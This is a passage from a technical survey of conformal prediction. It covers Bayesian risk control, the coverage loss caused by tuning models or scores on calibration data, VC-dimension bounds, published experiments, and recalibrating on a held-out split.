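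For independent draws from a continuous distribution, the n positions divide the interval into n+1 gaps whose lengths follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. This means that every way of dividing the interval is equally likely. Snell and Griffiths assume the worst about the curve between the known heights, giving each gap the loss at its upper end and giving the last gap the maximum loss B. The result is a random upper bound on the expected loss,

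L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where the U's are the gap lengths and the ℓ's are the calibration losses in increasing order. Each gap has an average length of 1/(n+1), so the mean of L⁺ is the left side of the conformal risk control rule. Requiring this mean to be at most α gives conformal risk control. Snell and Griffiths propose choosing the lowest threshold for which L⁺ ≤ α with probability at least 1−δ. Their theorem guarantees that, given the observed losses, the expected loss is at most α with at least this posterior probability, whatever prior the user started from.

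For ordinary coverage, the Bayesian calculation gives the same result as the binomial one. If the threshold is the k-th smallest score, n−k of the calibration losses are 1 and the rest are 0, so L⁺ is the total length of n+1−k gaps. That total follows the same Beta distribution as the rule's true miss rate, so the threshold for the 100 photographs must again be the 96th smallest score.

With graded losses, the Bayesian method can give smaller sets than a crude frequentist bound. Snell and Griffiths controlled the share of missed labels on COCO images, using 1,000 calibration examples and a permitted failure rate of 5%. Over 10,000 random splits, conformal risk control exceeded the target loss 43.8% of the time and averaged 2.93 labels per set. Their Bayesian method exceeded it 5.1% of the time and averaged 3.04 labels, while risk-controlling prediction sets never exceeded it and averaged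 3.57. Snell and Griffiths used Hoeffding's bound for the last method, and that bound is loose, so much of the extra size may come from the bound rather than the guarantee. The Bayesian method can also be cautious. In a simulation with only 10 calibration examples, it exceeded the target in 0.11% of trials, far below the permitted 5%, and its average loss was 17.6% against a target of 40%.

Lou and Luo argue that Bayesian and frequentist probabilities coincide here when the new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data and the scores are continuous. For ordinary coverage, this follows from the Beta distribution. The argument is less complete for graded losses, because the Dirichlet distribution describes the gaps before anyone has seen the losses, whereas the posterior probability is conditional on the observed losses. The 5.1% failure rate on COCO is encouraging, but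 it comes from only one dataset and one loss.

### Guarantees and set sizes compared

The increase in set size depends on the scores. In the COCO experiment, the average set was 4% larger with the Bayesian guarantee than with conformal risk control. For ordinary coverage, regression with normally distributed errors gives a simple comparison, because the width of an interval then depends only on its coverage. The table uses a 90% target and δ = 5%. Relative width is the width of an interval with the rule's average true coverage, divided by the width of an ideal interval that covers exactly 90%.

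| Correction | Guarantee | Score used (n = 100) | Average true coverage (n = 100) | Chance of true coverage below 90% (n = 100) | Relative width (n = 100) | Relative width (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tuned to the target | None | 90th | 89.1% | 58% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ | Marginal coverage of at least 90% | 91st | 90.1% | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss of at most 10%, for any bounded monotone loss | 91st | 90.1% | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
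| Exact binomial tail | True coverage of at least 90%, with probability at least 95% | 96th | 95.0% | 2.4% | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian quadrature | Expected loss of at most 10%, with posterior probability at least 95% | 96th | 95.0% | 2.4% | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Hoeffding's margin | True risk of at most 10%, with probability at least 95% | None; returns every answer | 100% | 0% | Unlimited | 1.13 |

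## How the shortfall grows when scores, models or settings are searched too

The corrections for a single threshold assume that the researcher fixed the structure without looking at the tuning data. Suppose the researcher uses the 100 photographs to choose among ten equally good models, setting each model's threshold at its 91st smallest score. True coverage can then average 85%, although each model alone would average 90.1%. The loss depends on how many candidates perform about equally well and how differently they rank the same examples. It can be almost zero, but if the structure is flexible enough to memorise the sample, true coverage can fall to zero.

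### Why the winning threshold tends to be too low

Suppose the researcher predicts each animal's weight from its photograph, using intervals f(x) ± t, where the score is the size of the error and t is the threshold. The model with the lowest threshold then has the narrowest intervals.

A model can have a low threshold because its errors are small or because these 100 photographs happened to be easy for it. With one fixed model, easy and hard samples nearly cancel out on average. A search that keeps the lowest threshold favors models for which the photographs happened to be easy, so the sampling errors in the thresholds no longer cancel. Those errors are of order 1/√n, and when the candidates are about equally good, so is the loss of coverage.

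Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets*, describe this search as an algorithm that builds K conformal prediction sets and returns the narrowest. Each set is valid on its own, but they warn that the validity of the selected set "does not follow readily". Liang and colleagues trace the problem to a loss of symmetry. The model is selected using the calibration examples but not the new one, so swapping the new photograph with one of the 100 calibration photographs could change which model is selected. Under the selected model, the new score tends to rank higher than a calibration score would.

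The shortfall can be calculated exactly in the smallest case, which has one calibration example and a coverage target of 50%. The threshold is then that example's score. With one fixed model, a new example's score is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so coverage is 1/2. If we instead have two equally good models with independent errors and keep the one with the lower threshold, the new example is covered only if its score is lower than both calibration scores. These three scores are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest, and coverage is 1/3.

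Raising the threshold to the next higher score cannot repair this shortfall. That correction allows for one extra score that is equally likely to take any rank. With 100 examples, it adds about one percentage point of coverage, however many models the researcher compared.

### Ten equally good models: a calculation

If the ten models' scores are independent across models and have the same continuous distribution, then with n = 100 and α = 0.1 each model's true coverage is an independent draw from the Beta(91, 10) distribution. The model with the lowest threshold then also has the lowest true coverage, because the score distributions are identical, so the chosen rule's true coverage is the minimum of the ten draws.

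Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), in *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, give the average of this minimum for a different situation with the same mathematics, in which someone calibrates one model on M separate samples and keeps the lowest threshold. The minimum exceeds t only if all M draws do, so

average true coverage = ∫₀¹ (1 − B(t))^M dt,

where B(t) is the probability that one draw is at or below t. For M = 10 this gives 85.1%. A quicker approximation subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The multiple is the average maximum of M standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for M = 10. With a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 2.96 points, the approximation gives 85.5%. It is slightly too high because the Beta distribution has a longer tail on the low side.

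The researcher cannot see this loss in the tuning sample, because each of the ten models covers 91 of the 100 photographs by construction. The researcher would therefore report 91% for a rule whose true coverage averages 85.1%, overstating it by 5.9 points on average, compared with 0.9 for a single fixed model. The chosen rule's true coverage is below 90% in 99.8% of samples and below 85% in 43%, compared with 45% and 5.5% for a single model.

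An auditor who sees only the threshold can't confirm that a search took place either, and can at best judge the threshold suspiciously low. Papamichalis and colleagues point out that every value a selected threshold can take could also have come from a valid calibration.

The coverage lost by choosing among ten equal models shrinks slowly as data are added, from about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 examples to about 0.5 with 10,000. The one-score correction shrinks much faster, to 0.01 points with 10,000 examples, so in large samples it is negligible compared with the loss from the search.

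It is unrealistic to assume that the models are independent, because models fitted to the same data tend to do badly on the same photographs. Their thresholds are therefore too high or too low together, and searching over them reduces coverage by less. Under the normal approximation, the loss would roughly halve if the errors in the thresholds had a pairwise correlation of 0.75, and there would be no loss if the ten models were identical.

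Coverage can fall further if the researcher picks the smallest set separately for each new photograph instead of choosing one model for all of them. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) constructs K rules such that, for every input, one rule chosen at random returns the empty set and the others return every possible answer. Each rule misses with probability 1/K, so with ten rules each has 90% coverage. But the smallest set is always empty, so choosing it always misses. In another of the paper's examples, the rules are independent, and each returns the empty set with probability α and every possible answer otherwise. With ten rules and a 90% target, the smallest set covers the true answer only if none of the ten sets is empty, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In both examples, the selection bias comes from comparing the sets for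 the new input itself, not from searching over a tuning sample.

### From a clear winner to a memorised sample

If one model is much better than the others, the search nearly always picks it, and the result is almost the same as if that model had been fixed in advance. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the nine other models' errors are twice as large as the best model's. With 100 photographs, the gap between the best model's threshold and a typical other model's is then about five times the standard deviation of their difference, so chance will almost never put the other model's threshold below the best model's.

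When the correction method of Liang and colleagues is applied to interval predictions like those above, a rival model can affect the corrected interval only if its 90th smallest score is at or below the winner's 91st. If no rival meets this condition, including the new example in the selection could not change the winner, and the corrected and uncorrected intervals are the same. The corrected interval has coverage of at least 90%, so the uncorrected interval falls short of 90% by no more than the probability that at least one rival meets the condition. The number of close rivals therefore matters more than the number of models tried. A search over 500 models, of which 498 are plainly poor, may reduce coverage no more than a search over two.

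The memorising score described earlier is the other extreme. It is 0 for the tuning photographs' correct labels and 1 for everything else, and its true coverage is zero. A search over every possible score function includes it. On the tuning photographs, its sets contain only the correct label, so no other rule with 100% empirical coverage can have smaller sets.

Changing the rank cannot fix the memorising score. All 100 tuning scores are 0, so the 91st, the 96th and the highest give the same threshold. In a fresh calibration sample, every true label would score 1, which would raise the threshold to 1. The prediction sets would then be valid but useless, because they would contain every label.

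### A bound that holds for any search

Both extremes fit into one argument, which Bai and colleagues use for searches over general classes of rules. Consider every rule that the search could return, meaning every combination of a structure and a threshold. Let Δ be the largest gap between empirical and true coverage among all of them. The chosen rule belongs to this class, so its own gap is at most Δ, and its empirical coverage is at least 1−α because the search required that. Therefore

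true coverage ≥ empirical coverage − Δ ≥ 1 − α − Δ.

The standard inequalities that limit Δ require independent draws from one distribution, but the search can use any method. The researcher may try every candidate, follow a gradient or adjust the settings by hand. However, the class must include every rule the search could have returned on another sample, not only those it tried on this one. For the memorising score, Δ is 100 points, so the bound gives no coverage guarantee.

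Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, work out the average of Δ for K structures, each with any threshold:

1. For one structure, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that the gap exceeds u at some threshold with probability at most 2·exp(−2nu²).
2. The probability that any of the K structures has such a gap is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2K·exp(−2nu²).
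3. The average of Δ is the integral of P(Δ > u) over all u. The bound in step 2 is above 1, and so of no use, until u reaches √(log(2K)/(2n)). Up to that point they replace it with 1, and beyond it they integrate the exponential.

With natural logarithms, the result is

average Δ ≤ √(log(2K)/(2n)) + 1/√(2n·log(2K)).

For ten structures and 100 examples, the two terms are 0.122 and 0.041, so the bound is 0.163. The second term could be half as large, because the last step of the proof drops a factor of 1/2 from the inequality used for the integral. Restoring it lowers the bound to 0.143. A separate bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla, as Liang and colleagues restate it, limits the coverage loss to 0.147 in the same case.

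Wu and colleagues use a simpler argument. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to every pair of a structure and a threshold and add up the failure probabilities, so their bound grows with the number of thresholds. With ten structures and a grid of 100 thresholds, there are 1,000 candidates, and the largest gap is at most 23.0 points with probability 95%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all the thresholds of a structure at once, which lowers the bound to 17.3 points.

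The next table compares the published bound with the calculation for equally good, independent models. All figures are for n = 100 and a 90% target, with every threshold at the 91st smallest score.

| Models compared (K) | Average true coverage | Loss from the search (points) | Chance of true coverage below 85% | Finite-class bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 0 | 5.5% | 14.4 |
| 2 | 88.4% | 1.7 | 11% | 14.3 |
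| 10 | 85.1% | 5.0 | 43% | 16.3 |
| 100 | 81.3% | 8.8 | 99.7% | 19.3 |

For ten models, the bound is about three times the calculated loss. Most of the bound does not depend on the number of candidates, because it is already 14.4 points for a single model, where there is no search and no loss. The bound exceeds the loss mainly because the inequality is general, as was the case for a single threshold. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight without further assumptions.

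The bound is more useful as a guide to how the loss grows than as a safety margin, because even for ten models it is 16.3 points, which exceeds a 10-point allowance for misses. It depends on the logarithm of K, so going from ten models to 1,000 raises it only to 22.1 points. For a fixed K, it is proportional to 1/√n. The calculated loss shows a similar pattern.

### Infinite classes and the number of parameters

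A search over continuous settings has infinitely many candidates, so log(2K) is infinite. Most of those candidates behave almost identically on any given sample, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how much their behavior varies. It is the largest number of examples for which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of covered and missed examples. One structure with a movable threshold has VC dimension 1, because no threshold can cover the higher-scoring of two examples while missing the lower-scoring one. The class containing every possible score function has infinite VC dimension.

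For a class with finite VC dimension D, the average of Δ is at most C·√(D/n), where C is a constant that does not depend on the class or the data. Quadrupling the number of examples, n, halves the bound. Without a value for C, the formula shows how the bound scales with D and n, but it can't be used to calculate the bound for a particular sample.

Zeng and colleagues replace D with d + 1, where d is the number of parameters that the researcher tunes. This would be convenient, since parameters are easy to count and VC dimensions are often hard to work out. They justify it with a lemma that bounds the VC dimension by d + 1 whenever the score is a continuous and bounded function of the parameters. The proof is wrong where they assert that continuity prevents d parameters from producing all the necessary orderings of d + 2 scores.

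One counterexample has a single parameter, λ, and three examples whose true answers have scores sin(λ), sin(λ + 120°) and sin(λ + 240°), which are continuous and bounded. At λ = 90° the first score is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so a threshold of 0 misses only the first example. At λ = 270° the first score is −1 and the other two are 0.5, so the same threshold covers only the first example. Shifting λ by 120° or 240° makes one of the other examples the only one missed or covered, and a very high or very low threshold covers all three or none. The three examples can therefore be covered or missed in all eight combinations, so the VC dimension is at least 3, while the lemma allows only 2.

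Tuning even one parameter of the score can fail as badly as memorising the data. Let the score be sin(λz), where z is some continuously distributed feature of an input and a candidate answer. For practically any 100 values of z, there is some enormous λ at which all 100 true answers score below −0.99. A search for the lowest threshold would tend to select such a λ. For a new case, sin(λz) then behaves almost like the sine of a random angle, which falls below −0.99 only about 4.5% of the time. Empirical coverage is therefore 91%, while true coverage is less than 5%. The same construction works for a million examples, so no constant C makes a bound of the form C·√(2/n) valid.

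The parameter count is correct under the stronger assumption that the score is a weighted sum of fixed scores whose weights the researcher tunes. A rule then covers an example when a linear function of the weights and the threshold is at or below zero, so the VC dimension is at most the number of free weights plus one. Zeng and colleagues study one such search, which combines three scores with weights that add up to 1. Two weights are free, so the dimension is at most 3.

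Other methods, such as vector scaling, do not have this linear form. Vector scaling applies a separate multiplier and offset for each class to the classifier's raw outputs before converting them into probabilities. It has no oscillating component like a sine wave, so its VC dimension may well be close to its parameter count, but continuity alone does not prove that. Even if it is, the bound is far too loose to predict the loss of coverage. With 1,000 classes there are 2,000 parameters, and for 6,000 examples √(2001/6000) is 0.58, before multiplying by C.

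Zeng and colleagues also conclude that vector scaling loses at least as much coverage as temperature scaling, which has one parameter. Their experiments support this ordering, but their argument from parameter counts does not establish it. That argument compares upper bounds on the loss, and the method with the larger bound may still have the smaller loss.

### Settings that leave the ranking unchanged

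A setting can be tuned on the calibration data without any loss of coverage if changing it never alters the order of the scores across all examples and answers, even if it can take infinitely many values. The k-th smallest calibration score then always belongs to the same example. The threshold moves with that example's score, and every new answer stays on the same side of it, so all values of the setting give identical prediction sets. Replacing every score by its logarithm or its square root has no effect for the same reason.

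Zeng and colleagues prove that temperature scaling with two classes is a case of this. The method raises each class probability to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is positive, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes, this raises the odds of each label to the power 1/T. If the true labels of two photographs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their odds are 9 and 4. At T = 2 the odds become 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.67. A positive power never changes the order of the odds, so one minus the probability ranks all the labels the same way at every temperature. The VC dimension across all temperatures is therefore 1, as it is for a single structure.

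The result depends on the choice of score. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), a common alternative, scores a candidate label by adding the total probability of the labels ranked above it to a random fraction of its own probability. If the true labels of two photographs rank first with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.74, and the random fractions are 0.5 and 0.6, their scores are 0.450 and 0.444. At T = 2 the scores become 0.375 and 0.377, so their order reverses.

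With three or more classes, temperature can change the ranking of examples even when the score is one minus the probability. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph probabilities of 52%, 48% and almost 0%, and another 58%, 21% and 21%, where the first number in each list is the true label's probability. At T = 2, the true labels' probabilities become 51% and 45%, so the ranking of the two photographs reverses.

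Temperature scaling still keeps each photograph's labels in their original order, but this is a weaker property than keeping the order across photographs. Zeng and colleagues recommend this weaker property as a constraint for more flexible tuning methods. The constraint reduces the number of rules the search can reach, so it can lower the largest gap Δ but not raise it. It does not guarantee zero loss, because the search can still change which photographs have the highest scores.

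## Measured gaps, and when reusing the data does little harm

In experiments that used the same data for tuning and for setting the threshold, the coverage loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. The loss was smallest when researchers tuned one or two settings that barely changed which examples had the highest scores, and largest when they trained a whole layer of a neural network on a few thousand images.

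### A tuned threshold without recalibration

Wu and colleagues tested DirectTune, which deploys the tuned threshold unchanged, on two datasets with an 80% coverage target. The larger was a 198-class subset of ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. They randomly split the photographs 50 times, each time using about 1,000 for tuning and about 2,000 each for training, calibration and testing. DirectTune covered 79.1% of the test photographs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between splits and therefore a standard error of about 0.2 points. Searching over structures on the tuning set and then resetting the threshold on the calibration set gave 80.1%. DirectTune's sets were also smaller, averaging 23.8 labels instead of 25.3.

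Tuning a single threshold cannot explain this result. With 1,000 examples and an 80% target, it should give an average coverage of 800/1,001, or 79.9%. DirectTune chose its threshold from a grid of 80 quantiles of the tuning scores, which can only raise that average. The measured coverage is nearly four standard errors below 79.9%. All 50 splits divide the same photographs, so the standard error doesn't measure variation across datasets, but the 79.9% prediction also applies to random splits of one fixed collection.

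The likely explanation is that DirectTune also searched over structures, although Wu and colleagues describe this inconsistently. They say DirectTune tunes only the threshold of a structure fixed in advance, but in one results table they list it with the methods that searched 16 structures, which were all the combinations of two scores, four dropout rates and two sizes for the layers added to a pretrained network.

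The set sizes in that table suggest that the search took place. For both methods with a fixed structure, the 95th percentile of set size is 2.22 times the average, even though one used a more cautious threshold. The ratio is 2.13 for DirectTune, and 2.13 and 2.14 for the two other methods that searched.

A search over 16 structures could easily cause a loss of this size. If the structures were equally good and their errors independent, the normal approximation used earlier for ten models would give a loss of about 2.2 points. The actual structures share a training set and a pretrained network, so their errors are correlated and the loss should be smaller. Several also performed similarly. In one split, the four best had average set sizes between 22.1 and 22.4 labels on the tuning data. No structure was best in more than half of the splits.

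The experiment therefore shows that this pipeline lost about one point of coverage without recalibration, but it does not measure the loss from tuning one threshold. If the structure was fixed after all, something other than threshold tuning must have caused most of the shortfall.

The second dataset, of 442 diabetes patients, is too small to detect the expected loss. Wu and colleagues used about 112 patients to choose between two settings of a Bayesian regression model and tune the threshold, then tested the result on about 67. DirectTune's coverage averaged 80.5% over 50 splits, with a standard error of about one point. The theoretical coverage is 79.6% for one tuned threshold and 80.7% for a threshold recalibrated on the 113 calibration patients. DirectTune's result is consistent with both, and the recalibrated method also covered 80.5%.

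Wu and colleagues take the greater variation in DirectTune's coverage between splits as a sign of optimistic bias. The standard deviation was 7.2 points with DirectTune and 6.6 after recalibration, but each has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Interval widths varied less with DirectTune than with recalibration. Most of the variation in coverage probably comes from the small test sets, since testing on only 67 patients would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 4.9 points.

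### Picking the narrowest intervals among many models

Liang and colleagues ran simulations that closely match the earlier calculation for equally good models. Each simulated example had 300 features and a numerical response. Each candidate model was a ridge regression (linear regression with shrunken coefficients) fitted on 300 training examples using 30 randomly chosen features. They used another 100 examples both to set each model's threshold at the split conformal rank for a 90% target and to select the model with the narrowest intervals. Because that rank already includes the one-score correction, any loss of coverage comes from the selection.

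They repeated each simulation 5,000 times, which gives standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 points. The table shows average coverage in two of their settings, one where only 15 of the 300 features affect the response and one where all 300 affect it equally.

| Models compared | Coverage, 15 features matter | Coverage, all 300 matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| 100 | 84.9% | 84.5% |
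| 200 | 86.5% | 82.9% |
| 400 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 800 | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| 1,600 | 83.7% | 81.5% |

When all features matter equally, every random set of 30 features is about equally useful, so the models perform similarly. With two models, the measured coverage is 88.3%, close to the 88.4% calculated for independent models. With 100 models, it is 84.5%, compared with a calculated 81.3%. The models' errors in the simulation are correlated because any two models both leave out about 81% of the features, so they tend to do badly on the same examples.

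When only 15 features matter, a model that happens to include several of them can clearly beat the rest, so luck has less effect on which model is selected. Coverage does not fall steadily as the number of models grows in this setting, and it was 1.6 points higher with 200 models than with 100. That difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it may be chance, or the larger collection may have contained a model that was more clearly the best.

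More calibration data reduced the coverage loss. With 200 models and all features equally useful, coverage rose from 80.0% with 50 examples to 85.1% with 200 and 87.9% with 600. Quadrupling the sample from 50 to 200 halved the shortfall from the target, as expected for a loss of order 1/√n. In the setting with 15 useful features, coverage with 600 examples was 89.8%, indistinguishable from the target.

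Coverage falls less when the candidates resemble each other. In a classification experiment with 150 calibration examples, Liang and colleagues chose among 14 to 38 random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests differed only in the number of trees and the rule for splitting them. Coverage was between 88.2% and 89.4%. With 14 equally good forests whose errors were independent, it would have fallen about four points, to around 86%.

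They also tested selection on real data about protein structure. They trained 400 models on 300 proteins, used 500 others to select a model and set its threshold, and measured coverage on 100 more. Over 100 random draws of these 600 proteins, uncorrected selection covered 88.1%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The average interval was about 3% narrower than that of the best single model with its own split conformal threshold. The loss of 1.9 points from the 90% target is much too large to be chance, but it is about half of what 400 equally good, independent models would lose. Liang and colleagues call it "quite mild" compared with the losses in their simulations. They trained the models only once, so the standard error does not show how much the loss would vary with other training data.

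### Adjusting a classifier's probabilities or training a new layer

Zeng and colleagues tuned image classifiers with methods that adjusted anywhere from one parameter to a full layer of weights. They used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with the APS score and a 90% target. For each method, they compared tuning and calibrating on the same images with tuning on a separate set. Their calibration sets had 2,500 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 5,000 from ImageNet, which has 1,000.

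The most flexible method was ConfTr (conformal training), which David Stutz and colleagues designed to train classifiers that produce small prediction sets. Zeng and colleagues added a fully connected layer to a trained classifier and used ConfTr to train only that layer. If the layer takes one output per class and returns one per class, it has about 10,000 parameters for CIFAR-100 and one million for ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that had to keep each image's labels in their original order.

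| Method | Added coverage gap on CIFAR-100 (points) | Added coverage gap on ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, 1 parameter | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Vector scaling, 200 or 2,000 parameters | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| ConfTr on an added layer | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| ConfTr, keeping the order of the labels | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The added gap is how much further coverage was from 90% when the same images were used for both purposes. Zeng and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures. With 2,500 calibration images, the true coverage of a single rule has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so an average over 30 repetitions would have a standard error of about 0.1. The two figures for temperature scaling are therefore too small to distinguish from zero or from each other, but the large gaps for vector scaling and ConfTr on ImageNet far exceed this error.

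Vector scaling can reduce coverage even though it doesn't search for small sets. It chooses the parameters that give the true labels the highest probability on the tuning images. If it overfits, the true labels get lower scores on those images than on new ones, which makes the threshold too low.

In a separate test with 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-100, Zeng and colleagues found only negligible added coverage gaps for several simpler methods. One method combined three scores using weights in steps of 0.1, which allows 66 combinations. Choosing among 66 equally good rules with independent errors would lose about 2.2 percentage points of coverage, but all three scores came from the same classifier, so the combinations probably gave very similar sets.

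The number of parameters does not fully explain the results. C-Adapter also adds a trained layer to the classifier, but its added gap was small. It is designed to shrink prediction sets without reducing the classifier's accuracy, which may limit how far the predictions can change. Vector scaling on ImageNet tuned only 0.4 parameters per image, but its added gap was larger than that of ConfTr on CIFAR-100, which tuned about four.

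Zeng and colleagues froze up to 40% of the vector-scaling parameters to isolate the effect of parameter count. They used 6,000 ImageNet images and 30 repetitions. The added gap was more than 50% larger with all 2,000 parameters than with 1,200. In another experiment with all the parameters, increasing the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 images roughly halved the gap.

Both effects are stronger than their theoretical bound suggests. A loss proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters, would grow by 29% in the first experiment and shrink by 23% in the second. A loss proportional to d/n would grow by 67% and shrink by 40%, which is closer to the measurements. However, two experiments over a narrow range are not enough to establish a general law.

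The ConfTr results need more caution than the others. Zeng and colleagues report added gaps of 5.5 and 21.3 points for this method in their main results, but in an appendix figure caption they describe the added gap as generally small for all datasets and scores. They do not explain the discrepancy.

### A measure that hides the direction

Zeng and colleagues call the added gap the tuning bias and define it as

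|(1−α) − coverage with reused data| − |(1−α) − coverage with separate data|.

The absolute values remove the direction of each gap. Suppose the target is 90%, and a rule covers 91% when tuning uses separate data and 89% when it reuses the calibration data. Both results are one point from the target, so the tuning bias is zero, even though reusing the data lowered coverage by two points and left it below the target. If reuse instead raises coverage from 90.5% to 92%, the tuning bias is 1.5 points, even though coverage stays above the target.

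The largest added gap, 21.3 points, must be a shortfall, because coverage cannot exceed 100% and so can be at most 10 points above a 90% target. By this definition, coverage fell to 68.7% or lower. The gaps for vector scaling are small enough that excess coverage could have caused them, but overfitting makes a shortfall far more likely.

Small losses of coverage may also look smaller than they are if the researchers average the absolute gap from each repetition. Results above and below the target then no longer cancel out, so ordinary variation between samples produces an average gap even when there is no bias, and a small loss adds little to it. With 2,500 calibration images, a true loss of 0.3 points would increase the average gap by only about 0.06 points. By the same calculation, the 0.14 points for temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 could correspond to a loss of about half a point.

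The signed difference between average coverage with separate data and with reused data would avoid both problems. Its standard error would also show whether a small difference was more than noise.

### The dispute over tolerable reuse

Zeng and colleagues conclude that researchers can choose a few simple settings on the calibration data without setting aside another sample. Their example is RAPS, a variant of the APS score that penalises low-ranked labels and usually needs extra data to choose the penalty. They argue that reuse is especially helpful when labelled data are too scarce to split. Support for their conclusion comes from their experiments rather than their bound, which still allows a coverage loss of 6.5 points for the roughly 300 penalties their search could have chosen with 1,000 examples.

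Reusing the data can make a serious coverage shortfall less likely, because a threshold set on more examples varies less. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled examples and a 90% target, and tuning on the calibration data lowers true coverage by 0.1 percentage points. If the researcher uses all 1,000 examples for both tuning and calibration, true coverage is below 88% in about 3% of samples. If the researcher tunes on half and calibrates on the other half, average coverage meets the target, but the chance of falling below 88% rises to about 7%. In this example, a shortfall this large remains less likely with reuse as long as tuning lowers coverage by less than about 0.6 points.

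The researcher does not know the loss in advance. A small average loss on CIFAR-100 is evidence about that dataset, classifier and tuning method, but it does not guarantee a small loss with others. For example, vector scaling added about one point to the gap on CIFAR-100, which some users might accept, but nearly seven on ImageNet, even with twice as many calibration images.

Measuring the loss takes fresh labelled data, which the researcher could have used to set the threshold instead. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that researchers don't need to combine the two steps when marginal coverage is the goal, because a separate calibration set provides the guarantee however large the search was.

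Some researchers keep the data separate even when they tune only a few settings. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapts the threshold to each input using a smooth function with two main settings, and chooses both on a separate sample to preserve the guarantee. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) adjusts the threshold for each class using a regression on nine class characteristics, and scales the adjustment down by one factor. It then resets the overall threshold on examples that the regression did not use, so the marginal guarantee still applies.

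The evidence supports reusing the data in limited cases. With one or two settings and several thousand examples, the loss of coverage is probably smaller than the ordinary variation between calibration samples, and a user who needs only approximate coverage may reasonably accept it. These measurements are not enough for a user who has to promise 90% coverage, because they show only that some searches did little harm.

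### What separates small losses from large ones

Whether tuning can reorder the scores seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Temperature scaling and the combinations of three scores reordered them too little to cause a measurable loss. ConfTr could reorder them a lot, but its added gap almost disappeared when each image's labels had to stay in their original order.

For a choice among separate models, the normal approximation gives a rough estimate of how much data is enough. Choosing among ten equally good, independent models requires about 8,500 examples to keep the average coverage loss below half a percentage point at a 90% target. If the errors in the models' thresholds have a correlation of 0.75, about 2,100 examples are enough. The 1.9-point loss on the protein data would fit 400 equally good models with a correlation of nearly 0.8, or fewer close rivals with less correlated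 errors.

Whether a sample is large enough therefore depends on the search. With a sample of 600, choosing among 200 regression models caused no detectable coverage loss when some models were clearly better than others, but a loss of about two points when they were equally good. For vector scaling on ImageNet, even 5,000 images were far too few.

All of these experiments used coverage targets of 80% or 90%. As with a single threshold, a smaller loss of coverage can be more serious at a higher target. With 1,000 examples, searching over ten equally good, independent models would raise the miss rate from 10% to about 11.5% at a 90% target, and from 1% to about 1.5% at a 99% target. That is about 15% more misses at the 90% target and about 50% more at the 99% target.

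## Setting the final threshold on a held-out calibration split

However large the search was, a researcher can still guarantee marginal coverage by setting the final threshold on labelled examples that the search did not use. The drawback is that the labelled data must be divided between choosing the structure and setting the threshold, which leaves fewer examples for each.

### The procedure

Wu and colleagues describe the procedure in full. In order, the researcher does the following:

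1. Divide the labelled data at random into a training set, a tuning set and a calibration set, and fit the model on the training set.
2. For each candidate structure, find the lowest threshold that meets the coverage target on the tuning set, and record the average set size at that threshold.
3. Keep the structure with the smallest sets and discard its threshold.
4. Compute the true labels' scores on the m calibration examples under that structure, and use the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the final threshold. Do this only once.

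Step 2 uses provisional thresholds only to make the comparison fair, since set sizes aren't comparable unless the rules cover about the same share of examples. If no candidate meets the target on the tuning set, Wu and colleagues take the one with the fewest misses. This can't harm coverage, because the final threshold comes from other data.

### Why the size of the search does not matter

The validity argument extends the rank proof for split conformal prediction by first conditioning on the training and tuning data. Given these data, the structure the search returned is a fixed function, however the search chose it. The calibration examples and the new example are still exchangeable, so their scores under this function are too, and the rank proof gives coverage of at least 1−α. This holds for any training and tuning data, so it also holds on average over them.

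The argument doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so it holds for 16 structures or infinitely many. A multiple-testing correction is necessary when a researcher tests many candidates on the same data and keeps one that passed, because it may have passed by luck. Here the researcher uses the calibration data for only one structure, so no correction is needed. If the search overfitted the tuning set, the true labels' scores will be higher on the calibration set than on the tuning set, which raises the threshold. This makes the prediction sets larger but doesn't lower their coverage.

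The high-probability guarantee also holds if the calibration examples are independent draws and the researcher uses the higher rank from the binomial formula in step 4.

### A run in which the threshold rose from 6.18 to 6.42

Wu and colleagues trace one of their 50 ImageNet-A splits. The search chose a structure whose score is the negative logarithm of a label's predicted probability. Its provisional threshold was 6.18, which keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.21%. The calibration images gave a threshold of 6.42, which lowers the minimum probability to 0.16%.

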